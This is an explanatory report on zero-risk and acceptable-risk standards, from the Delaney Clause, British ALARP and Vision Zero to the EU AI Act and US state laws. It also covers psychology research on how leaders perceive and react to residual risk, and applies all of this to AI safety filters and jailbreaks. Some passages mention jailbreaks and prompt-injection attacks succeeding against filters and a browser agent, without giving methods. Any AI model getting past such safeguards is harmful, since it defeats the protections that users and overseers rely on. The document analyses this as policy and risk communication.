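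Congress had a good reason for this, because scientists had testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. When Congress extended the ban to colourings in 1960, the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, asked it not to give his department the power to allow small amounts, because officials had no reliable way to choose them. He promised to ask for that power if scientists ever found a way. An official today could make a similar argument about AI safeguards, since developers can't say how often an undiscovered attack will succeed.

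Better testing then made the clause harder to apply. Scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958, but by 1978 they knew of 37, along with more than 500 animal carcinogens, according to industry figures in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987).

Congress had allowed farmers to give carcinogenic drugs to livestock if an approved test found "no residue" in the meat. The FDA interpreted "no residue" to mean an amount too small to raise the risk of cancer significantly. The Justice Department (1995) rejected that interpretation, concluding that the FDA could not call meat free of residue when a test had detected some. As laboratory instruments improved, the same meat could therefore become illegal because a more sensitive test detected residue that earlier tests had missed.

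A ban on AI models with any known jailbreak would have the same flaw. The models that researchers tested most thoroughly would be the most likely to be banned, so developers would have a reason to test less.

### Why the courts refused to exempt trivial risks

In 1986 the FDA tried to exempt two cosmetic dyes. A scientific panel had put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The FDA argued that the law did not cover risks below one in a million. The D.C. Circuit cited an industry estimate that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days would carry a one-in-a-million risk. The judges agreed that the dyes' risks were trivial, but ruled "with some reluctance" that Congress had allowed no exceptions.

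The two risks look less alike when converted into numbers of cancers. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans alive at the time had faced the worst-case risk, Orange No. 17 would have had about a 1 in 80 chance of causing even one cancer, while Red No. 19 would have caused about 27. Both figures are overestimates, but an official could reasonably refuse to accept 27 cancers for a lipstick colour.

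The court thought Congress might have reasoned that the public would lose little from a ban, since some members had said colourings had no value except their looks, and that it could always change the law. But the court also recognised that zero tolerance for one harm could increase total harm. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might switch to a toxic dye that did not cause cancer but carried a one-in-10-million risk.

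### Pesticides in 1996 and Red No. 3 in 2025

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make a similar exception for four pesticides, but in 1992 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the ban applied "regardless of the degree of risk involved". The ban did not cover raw crops, for which regulators weighed the need for an adequate food supply against consumers' health, as the *Legislative History of the Pesticide Residues Amendment of 1954* explains. It did apply when processing concentrated a pesticide above the level allowed on the raw crop. The EPA cited research suggesting that the law might therefore ban some pesticides while permitting more dangerous ones.

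In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress set a single pesticide standard for raw and processed foods, a "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result. The FDA had long used similar words for other additives, and *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (*Regulation*, 1985) points out that nobody had taken them to mean zero risk. The new standard lets regulators accept a very small risk, though it sounds almost as strict as the old one.

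The Delaney Clause still covers other additives and colourings, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to ban the dye Red No. 3 from food and swallowed medicines. In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the FDA said that the dye met the standard of reasonable certainty of no harm, but that the clause required a ban "as a matter of law" regardless. High doses cause thyroid tumours in male rats, through a hormonal process to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. The FDA estimated that the heaviest consumers take in 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. A daily dose about 143 times as high, 35.8 milligrams per kilogram, had no harmful effect on the rats' thyroid hormones, although the order gives the safety factor as 210.

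An absolute rule settles how much risk to accept, but an agency still has to enforce it, and the ban took decades. The FDA stopped allowing the dye in cosmetics in 1990 because of the tumours in rats, but did not act on food until after campaigners petitioned in 2022. Food manufacturers can use it until 15 January 2027, and drug manufacturers for another year.

### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

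British employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains this standard in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). In 1949 the Court of Appeal ruled that the standard means weighing a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer can refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

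The gross disproportion test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE has no formula for it, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb. They expected operators to take a precaution that cost up to three times its benefit where workers were at risk. Where the public was at risk, the limit was twice the benefit for low risks and ten times for high ones. If a precaution would prevent harm worth £100,000, a nuclear operator might have to spend up to £200,000 on it when the risk to the public is low, and up to £1 million when it is high.

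HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* also gives limits for one person's risk of death in a year.

| Yearly risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
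| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE proposes a limit of one in 5,000 a year on the risk of a single accident at a major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people.

HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite", because the risks in most industries are well below them. In 1999–2000 the risk for construction workers was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit. Most of the pressure to improve comes from the duty to keep reducing risks that are already tolerable.

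Regulators don't decide on the numbers alone. Gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were endangering tenants to avoid paying for simple checks. Britain has also banned a few hazards outright, including 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain. A regulator using this approach can still demand zero risk after considering whether anything less would work.

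HSE first published its reasoning on tolerable risk in 1988. Some people thought public discussion of such risks "simply provokes objections", but HSE believed the public ought to have an accurate account of them.

### Applying the British test to a filter

A safety team could use the gross disproportion test to choose a threshold. In the invented chatbot example, the lower threshold flags about 100 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches. If each false alarm wastes £1 of a user's time, each extra catch costs £100. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the lower threshold is worthwhile if the extra harmful requests it catches would each do at least £100 of damage on average. If the test requires precautions that cost up to ten times the damage they prevent, £10 is enough. The comparison is imperfect because employers pay for their own precautions, while a filter's users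 bear most of the cost of false alarms.

The numerical limits are harder to apply to AI because HSE could check them against decades of deaths in each industry, and nobody has comparable records for AI. HSE's reliance on good practice is more useful. HSE expects employers to take established precautions whatever their own risk estimates are, and won't accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to do less. Under FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard, developers would similarly be expected to match defences that others already use.

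The British test has also been criticized. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law, according to *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025). A government taskforce on nuclear regulation took up the issue in November 2025. The government then promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and appointed experts to review how the nuclear industry applies HSE's framework, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September 2026. The government expects to finish all the reforms by the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement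 reforms* (2026).

*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, warns that treating caution as inefficiency changes how much risk counts as acceptable. A test without fixed numbers can adapt to new hazards, but a government in a hurry can also loosen it.

### Vision Zero and three meanings of zero

Sweden's road safety policy provides the best argument for aiming at zero. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The policy assumes that drivers will always make mistakes, and makes the people who design roads and vehicles responsible for keeping those mistakes from being fatal. For example, engineers put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, so that a driver who drifts across hits a cable instead of an oncoming car. Deaths on those roads fell by about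 three-quarters.

A target of 200 deaths a year would suggest that the first 200 were acceptable. A goal of zero makes every death a reason to ask what the designers could have done differently, and makes it harder to blame the victim and move on. Limiting an AI agent's permissions follows the same logic.

Sweden kept its roads open while it worked to make them safe. Leaders who demand zero errors may be setting a goal, imposing a condition of release or asking for a promise.

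| Meaning of zero | Example | What one failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Vision Zero | The designers have more to fix |
| Condition of release | The Delaney Clause | The product must leave the market |
| Promise | A vendor's claim that its product "stops" prompt injection | The vendor misled its customers |

A safety team can accept zero risk as a goal while saying that it has not reached it. Requiring zero risk before release is reasonable if people can easily do without the product, as with a food dye, or if a single failure would be catastrophic. US officials reportedly wanted this condition in June 2026, when they asked for a version of Fable 5 that nobody could jailbreak. A promise of zero risk is the hardest to defend, because no number of clean tests can show that a filter will never fail.

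### Whether zero targets reduce harm

The evidence that zero targets save lives is mixed. Road deaths in Sweden fell by about 60%, from 541 in 1997 to a little over 200 in 2024. In Great Britain, which had no national zero target, they fell by 55%, from about 3,600 to about 1,600. Sweden also fell far short of its first interim target, which was to halve deaths by 2007. The barriers worked, but countries can build them without adopting a goal of zero.

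Workplace results are less encouraging. Sherratt and Dainty (2017) studied large British construction companies and found that serious accidents seemed slightly more likely on projects with a zero-accident policy. This doesn't show that the policies caused accidents, because companies may adopt such policies for their most dangerous projects.

Zero targets can also lead people to hide failures. Workers may not report a sprained wrist if doing so would lose their team a bonus, and managers then miss the warning a minor injury can give. In 2012 GAO found little research on whether safety rewards discourage reporting, although several experts thought certain types of programme did. Vision Zero is less exposed to this problem because road deaths are hard to conceal. An AI developer can easily conceal missed jailbreaks, and can lower its count by looking less hard for them. Meta's staff in Japan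 reached zero on one measure by deleting the scam ads that regulators were likely to search for.

A company that wants zero harmful replies should therefore reward staff for finding them and judge managers partly on how quickly they fix what staff report.

### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to eliminate or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible. It allows some risk to remain if that risk "is judged to be acceptable". The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required training data to be "free of errors and complete", but lawmakers added "to the best extent possible" before adopting the Act.

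In practice, the developer judges first, although the phrase "is judged" does not specify who does so. The developer has to run the risk management process and, for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, certifies its own system. Independent bodies check some systems, including many in medical devices. National authorities can investigate later and can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

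Developers must also state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so a developer could choose a flattering measure, such as the share of all decisions that are correct. Buyers should therefore ask for recall and the false positive rate as well. The UK, by contrast, plans to set minimum standards for scanning tools, based on advice from Ofcom.

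These duties don't apply yet. A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and gave developers of AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the deadlines were moved partly so that technical standards would be available first. Those standards could make "acceptable" more specific, but until they are ready, developers have little guidance on what it means.

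### The code of practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT have separate rules, and the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers follow them. For the most capable models, developers who sign the code agree to decide in advance what level of each severe risk they will accept, and to justify the decision. They define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must not release the model until they have reduced the risk. If the model is already available, they may have to restrict or withdraw it.

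The code also requires a safety margin, which is a gap between the risk a developer estimates and the most it would accept. This differs from Anthropic's margin, which consists of blocked harmless requests. The gap allows for tests that miss some of what a model can do, and for safeguards that attackers later get past. Suppose a developer would not accept a model that helps a novice with eight of the ten steps in making a weapon. If its tests could easily miss two steps, it should act when they show that the model helps with six.

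Under the code, a developer has to say how much risk is too much, so it can't comply just by saying that every system makes mistakes. But each company writes its own criteria, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model. The EU's AI Office can challenge their reasoning. Its enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the amendments didn't change that date, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

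### Disclosure without a limit in US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so a developer that promised zero risk could face more legal trouble than one that admitted to a small risk.

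California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. HSE's limit for industrial accidents uses almost the same number of deaths, but also says the chance of such an accident should not exceed one in 5,000 a year. California's law gives no maximum probability, but requires each developer to publish and follow a threshold that the developer sets itself.

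## What experiments show about explaining risk that cannot be removed

Congress banned carcinogenic additives outright partly because nobody knew how to set a safe dose. But people also pay extra to eliminate a risk completely when they know exactly how small the remaining risk is. Psychologists and economists have studied this preference since the 1970s, along with how people understand error rates and react to a machine's mistakes. Most of their participants were students or members of the public, and only a few studies included people who make decisions like a minister's or chief executive's.

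### The extra value of certainty

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people a hypothetical choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble was worth 3,200 on average, but 80% of the participants chose the certain sum. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

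These answers are hard to reconcile. If u(x) is the value someone puts on a sum x, preferring the certain 3,000 means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives the second choice, a 25% chance of 3,000 against a 20% chance of 4,000, so the preference shouldn't change. Kahneman and Tversky called the extra weight people give to a sure thing the certainty effect.

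Researchers have since found the effect in 19 countries, though it was usually weaker than in 1979. Only about 59% of 143 earlier versions of the test showed it. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues discuss a 2024 argument that the effect could come from careless answers. When the chances are 20% and 25%, the two options are almost equally attractive, so people make more mistakes, some of which look like a change of preference.

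To test this, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose between 18 pairs of gambles, 11 times each, and timed every choice. People tend to answer faster when they have a clear preference, so the researchers counted a preference as real only if the student had picked one option at least as often as the other within every possible time limit. The method revealed a preference in almost 90% of cases, and the certainty effect still appeared often, so random mistakes can't account for it.

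A filter makes millions of decisions, so its average performance ought to matter more to a leader than any single result. But people don't fully think this way even when they know a choice will be repeated. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* reports seven studies with 2,391 participants, in which repetition weakened the certainty effect (the extra weight people give to sure outcomes) without eliminating it. Prompts to think about the long run made no reliable difference.

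### What people pay to remove the last of a risk

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, measured the preference for zero risk in dollars. Interviewers showed more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, either a $10 insecticide or a $2 toilet cleaner. They said each product caused two kinds of injury, with 15 of each for every 10,000 bottles sold, and asked how much more the shoppers would pay for safer versions. The table shows the average extra amount shoppers said they would pay for each successive cut of five injuries of each kind.

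| Product and household | From 15 to 10 | From 10 to 5 | From 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 |
| Insecticide, young children | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 |

Each cut in the insecticide's risk prevented the same number of injuries. Economic theory predicts that people will pay less for each further cut, and they did until the last one, which parents valued more than ten times as highly as the cut before it.

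The shoppers were even less willing to accept a small increase in risk. When interviewers proposed one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles, 62% to 77% of shoppers, depending on the product and household, refused to buy at any discount. The rest wanted a discount for each added injury at least six times what they would have paid to prevent one. Nobody spent real money, so the dollar amounts are rough. But the result suggests that a safety team will find it harder to loosen a strict filter than to launch a looser one, even if the final miss rate is the same.

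*Probabilistic Insurance* (Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, 1997) reports surveys about insurance policies with a small chance that the insurer won't pay a valid claim. People wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept a 1% chance of not being paid, although a discount of about 1% would roughly cover the average loss.

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when a risk provokes strong emotion, people's concern changes little even if the probability changes a great deal. In an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), the typical student would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical student would pay $1 and $18. If a team halves the rate of harmful replies to suicidal teenagers, the public may therefore be almost as upset as before.

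### Elimination at the cost of more harm

People sometimes choose to eliminate one risk even when another option would reduce total harm more. For *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) mailed a questionnaire to legislators, judges, chief executives, economists, environmentalists and experts on waste policy. One question described leaking landfills that caused eight cancers a year in a large city and four in a smaller one. Respondents ranked three ways of spending a limited budget.

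| Plan | Cancers left in the large city | Cancers left in the small city | Cancers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean both sites partly | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Clean the small city's site completely | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the large city | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The complete clean-up prevents one fewer cancer than either of the other plans, but 42% of respondents did not rank it last. Baron and colleagues call this zero-risk bias. The figure probably overstates the preference, since someone ranking the plans at random would also not rank it last two times in three. Only 11% ranked the complete clean-up first. In a version where each plan prevented six cancers, 18% preferred it to both of the others.

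Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least. The landfill experiment is some evidence that officials find eliminating a risk attractive, but it doesn't show that most of them would accept extra deaths to do it.

### When wanting zero is reasonable

A leader who distrusts the stated error rate has a good reason to prefer eliminating the risk. Suppose a developer reports that one in 10,000 harmful requests gets through its filter. A minister thinks this is probably right, but sees a 10% chance that the test missed something and the true rate is one in 100. The minister should then expect about 11 failures per 10,000 harmful requests, nearly all of them due to the chance that the test was wrong.

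If the developer halves its measured rate, the minister's estimate falls only from about 10.9 to 10.5, because the minister still doubts the test. Removing the dangerous ability from the product reduces the estimate to zero, whichever rate was right. Doubting a test in this way is often sensible. For example, stronger attacks raised the measured failure rate of one version of Anthropic's browser agent from 1.4% to 16.7%.

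Eliminating a risk can also save the work of monitoring it. One explanation that Viscusi and colleagues give for the extra payment, and consider compatible with rational choice, is that people no longer have to worry or think about the risk. A company that gives its AI agent no access to payments doesn't need to monitor the agent for fraudulent ones. The respondents to the landfill questionnaire may similarly have assumed that a completely clean site would need no more inspections, though Baron and colleagues acknowledge that a postal survey can't establish people's reasons.

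Viscusi and colleagues also offer less flattering explanations. People may overestimate small risks, and so believe they are removing more risk than they are. Or they may know the correct probability but give it too much weight. Better information could correct the overestimate but might not change the weight.

To find out whether a leader distrusts the stated failure rate or objects to any failures, a safety team can ask whether the leader would accept the rate if an independent laboratory confirmed it. If so, the team should arrange the test. If not, repeating the number will achieve little, and the team should discuss whether the product's benefits justify any failures at all.

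### Counts, percentages and words

Even a leader who trusts an error rate may misunderstand it. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students problems like this one. About 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. What is the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer?

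In percentages, the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096), or about 7.8%. The calculation is much easier with counts of people, which the researchers call natural frequencies. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, along with about 95 of the 990 healthy women. So 8 of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer. The students reasoned correctly on 16% of problems with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Such counts already include the base rate, so counting a filter's correct and false flags in a million requests helps in the same way.

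Hoffrage and Gigerenzer repeated the exercise with 48 doctors in 1998, and the share of correct answers rose from 10% with percentages to 46% with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined 20 years of studies and found a smaller gain, from about 4% to 24%. Most people still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies, so a safety team should tell executives the precision instead of leaving them to work it out.

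Counts can also make the same risk more alarming. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from hospital. When told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused, compared with 21% when told that similar patients had a 20% chance of violence. The researchers attributed the difference to clinicians picturing violent people when they read counts. News outlets probably had a similar effect on readers when they converted OpenAI's 0.15% of users into more than a million people, though neither figure was wrong. A team that gives both the count and the percentage is harder to accuse of choosing the more convenient one.

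Words such as "very likely" leave more room for misunderstanding than numbers do. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how 223 people interpreted the panel's terms for probability. The panel used "very likely" for a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. Readers disagreed widely about what such terms meant and tended to interpret them as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their views on climate change also affected their interpretations. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their answers closer to each other and to the official meaning. Budescu and colleagues found the same benefit in a 2014 study of 24 countries.

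Officials who read such words at work also disagree about what they mean. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by former CIA officer Richards Heuer, describes a test of 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They gave similar probabilities for "better than even" but very different ones for most other phrases. Readers probably disagree as widely about what "very low" means in AI developers' risk reports.

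### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Safety teams sometimes leave out margins of error because they fear looking incompetent. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. The experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone or with a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range made the figure seem less certain but had little effect on trust in the number or its source. A verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more, but still only slightly.

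These results support writing a range such as "between 1 and 3 in 10,000" instead of "some attacks may succeed". But the participants were reading official statistics and had no reason to blame the statisticians for unemployment. A company that publishes its filter's miss rate is describing its own product's failures. Readers might trust its figures more because of the range and still want the product withdrawn.

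Some disclosures do reduce trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after learning that those others had used AI for their work. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. If error rates work the same way, a company will lose some trust by publishing them and more if a journalist finds them first, as happened to Meta.

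### How people react to a machine's mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts, including its errors. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human.

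In 2018, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments were strictly limited. Involving leaders in choosing a filter's threshold might therefore make them more tolerant of its errors, though a leader who sets the threshold badly could make the filter worse.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer a reason why people give up on a model that is better on average. In unpredictable situations, their participants preferred human judgment because they thought it had the best chance of giving an almost perfect answer. A model that consistently makes moderate errors has little appeal to someone who hopes for no error. This resembles the certainty effect, and it suggests that a leader may reject a filter with a known miss rate in favour of human reviewers whose miss rate nobody has measured.

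In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that members of the public generally followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their job, relied on algorithmic advice less and were less accurate as a result. The public's trust is compatible with the finding that people distrust algorithms after seeing them fail, because the participants in this study hadn't just watched the algorithm fail. Trust in a product may therefore be high at launch and fall sharply after the first well-publicised mistake.

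Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, surveyed 4,566 people in three studies and found that many would ride in a self-driving car only if it met extremely high safety standards, partly because most people consider themselves better than average drivers. To people who believe that, a car that is 10% safer than the average driver sounds less safe than driving themselves. The researchers had little success in changing this attitude. Comparing an AI moderator with the average human moderator could likewise fail to persuade an executive who thinks the company's own staff are unusually good.

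Recent work on chatbots has also found excessive trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants answers from language models with explanations, and the participants overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, participants judged its accuracy better. Someone who starts with too much confidence in a chatbot will be more shocked by its first serious error, so a vendor that wants customers to tolerate errors later has a reason to correct their expectations early.

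### From stating numbers to sharing decisions

*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes how risk communicators learned from their failures. At first they tried only to get the numbers right. When that didn't satisfy the public, they published the numbers, and later explained what they meant. Next they argued that people already accepted similar risks, and that the benefits made this one worth accepting. They then learned to treat people with respect, and finally to make them partners in the decision. Fischhoff thought that communicators needed all of these steps, because a partner still needs accurate numbers.

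Anthropic's dispute with the White House went through several of the same steps. The company argued, in effect, that people already accepted a similar risk from other public models, and the final agreement gave the government a role in testing new safeguards. But the new classifier was introduced at the same time, so we can't tell from this dispute how much the partnership mattered.

Trust also depends on what happened before the explanation. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news reduced trust much more than good news increased it. Slovic argued that bad events are more visible and that safe days don't make the news. Similarly, nobody hears about the requests a filter blocks correctly.

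Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found that this imbalance depends partly on what people already believe. In their British study of genetically modified food, opponents gave more weight to bad news, but supporters did not. An administration that already distrusted a developer could therefore see a jailbreak as confirmation of its view, while the developer's admirers could see it as an isolated fault.

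### Studies of officials, judges and executives

None of these experiments tested whether a minister or chief executive would keep a real AI system running. The landfill survey comes closest to testing how leaders judge an unavoidable failure. Baron and colleagues also asked who should pay for polluted groundwater in different cases. In one, the company had broken government standards. In another, it had followed the standards but had not used the best technology. In a third, it had followed the standards and used the best technology, and nobody could have prevented the leak. The table gives the average share of the clean-up cost that each group assigned to the company, with the government paying the rest.

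| Group | Questionnaires returned | Broke standards | Met standards | Used best technology, leak unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 89 of 200 | 97% | 59% | 46% |
| Legislators | 104 of 1,170 | 97% | 63% | 40% |
| Chief executives | 60 of 418 | 99% | 54% | 46% |
| Waste experts | 29 of 100 | 100% | 80% | 67% |

Across all groups, the company's average share fell from 98% when it had broken the standards to 47% when the leak was unavoidable. For an unavoidable leak, 27% of respondents would still have made the company pay everything, and 25% would have charged it nothing. An AI developer that argues a failure was unavoidable should show that it used the best available defences and say what it will do for the people its product harms.

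Many respondents also cared more about who had caused a problem than about where money would do the most good. The survey described a company that had illegally dumped harmless waste, and a dangerous site whose owner had gone out of business. Cleaning up either would cost the same. About half preferred to make the company clean up its own waste. Officials may likewise insist that a developer fix a jailbreak that has embarrassed it, even when the same engineers could prevent more harm elsewhere.

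The sample was far from representative. The judges were retired or semi-retired, legislators could have staff answer for them, and more than nine in ten legislators didn't reply. The cases were also invented, so the respondents faced no voters or shareholders.

Skill with numbers doesn't seem to protect professionals from the certainty effect. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) tested 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. One problem offered a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $1.39 million on average, but the 1% chance of nothing puts many people off. The accountants chose much as the students did, and those who scored well on a test of careful reasoning still showed the effect.

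The accountants also chose differently depending on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as lives saved or deaths, or as business gains or losses. Reyna and colleagues argue that experts rely on the simple meaning of a choice, such as "some money" versus "possibly nothing", even when they can do the arithmetic. A finance director may therefore see "no attacks succeed" and "one attack in a million succeeds" as different kinds of outcome. The director may also react differently to "99.9% blocked" and "one in 1,000 gets through".

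*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and members of the public responded to decision problems. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the researchers worded the options. They were also more inclined than the public to favor the existing policy and to continue with a failing project because they had already spent money on it.

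Regulators' real decisions show some of the same tendencies. Viscusi and Hamilton's *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* examined the clean-up of 130 hazardous waste sites in the United States. Political factors and biases in risk perception largely explained the risk levels regulators aimed for. The regulators also treated risks to people who might one day live near a site the same as risks to people who already did. A regulator who treats AI failures this way would respond as strongly to a jailbreak that criminals might use as to one they are using now.
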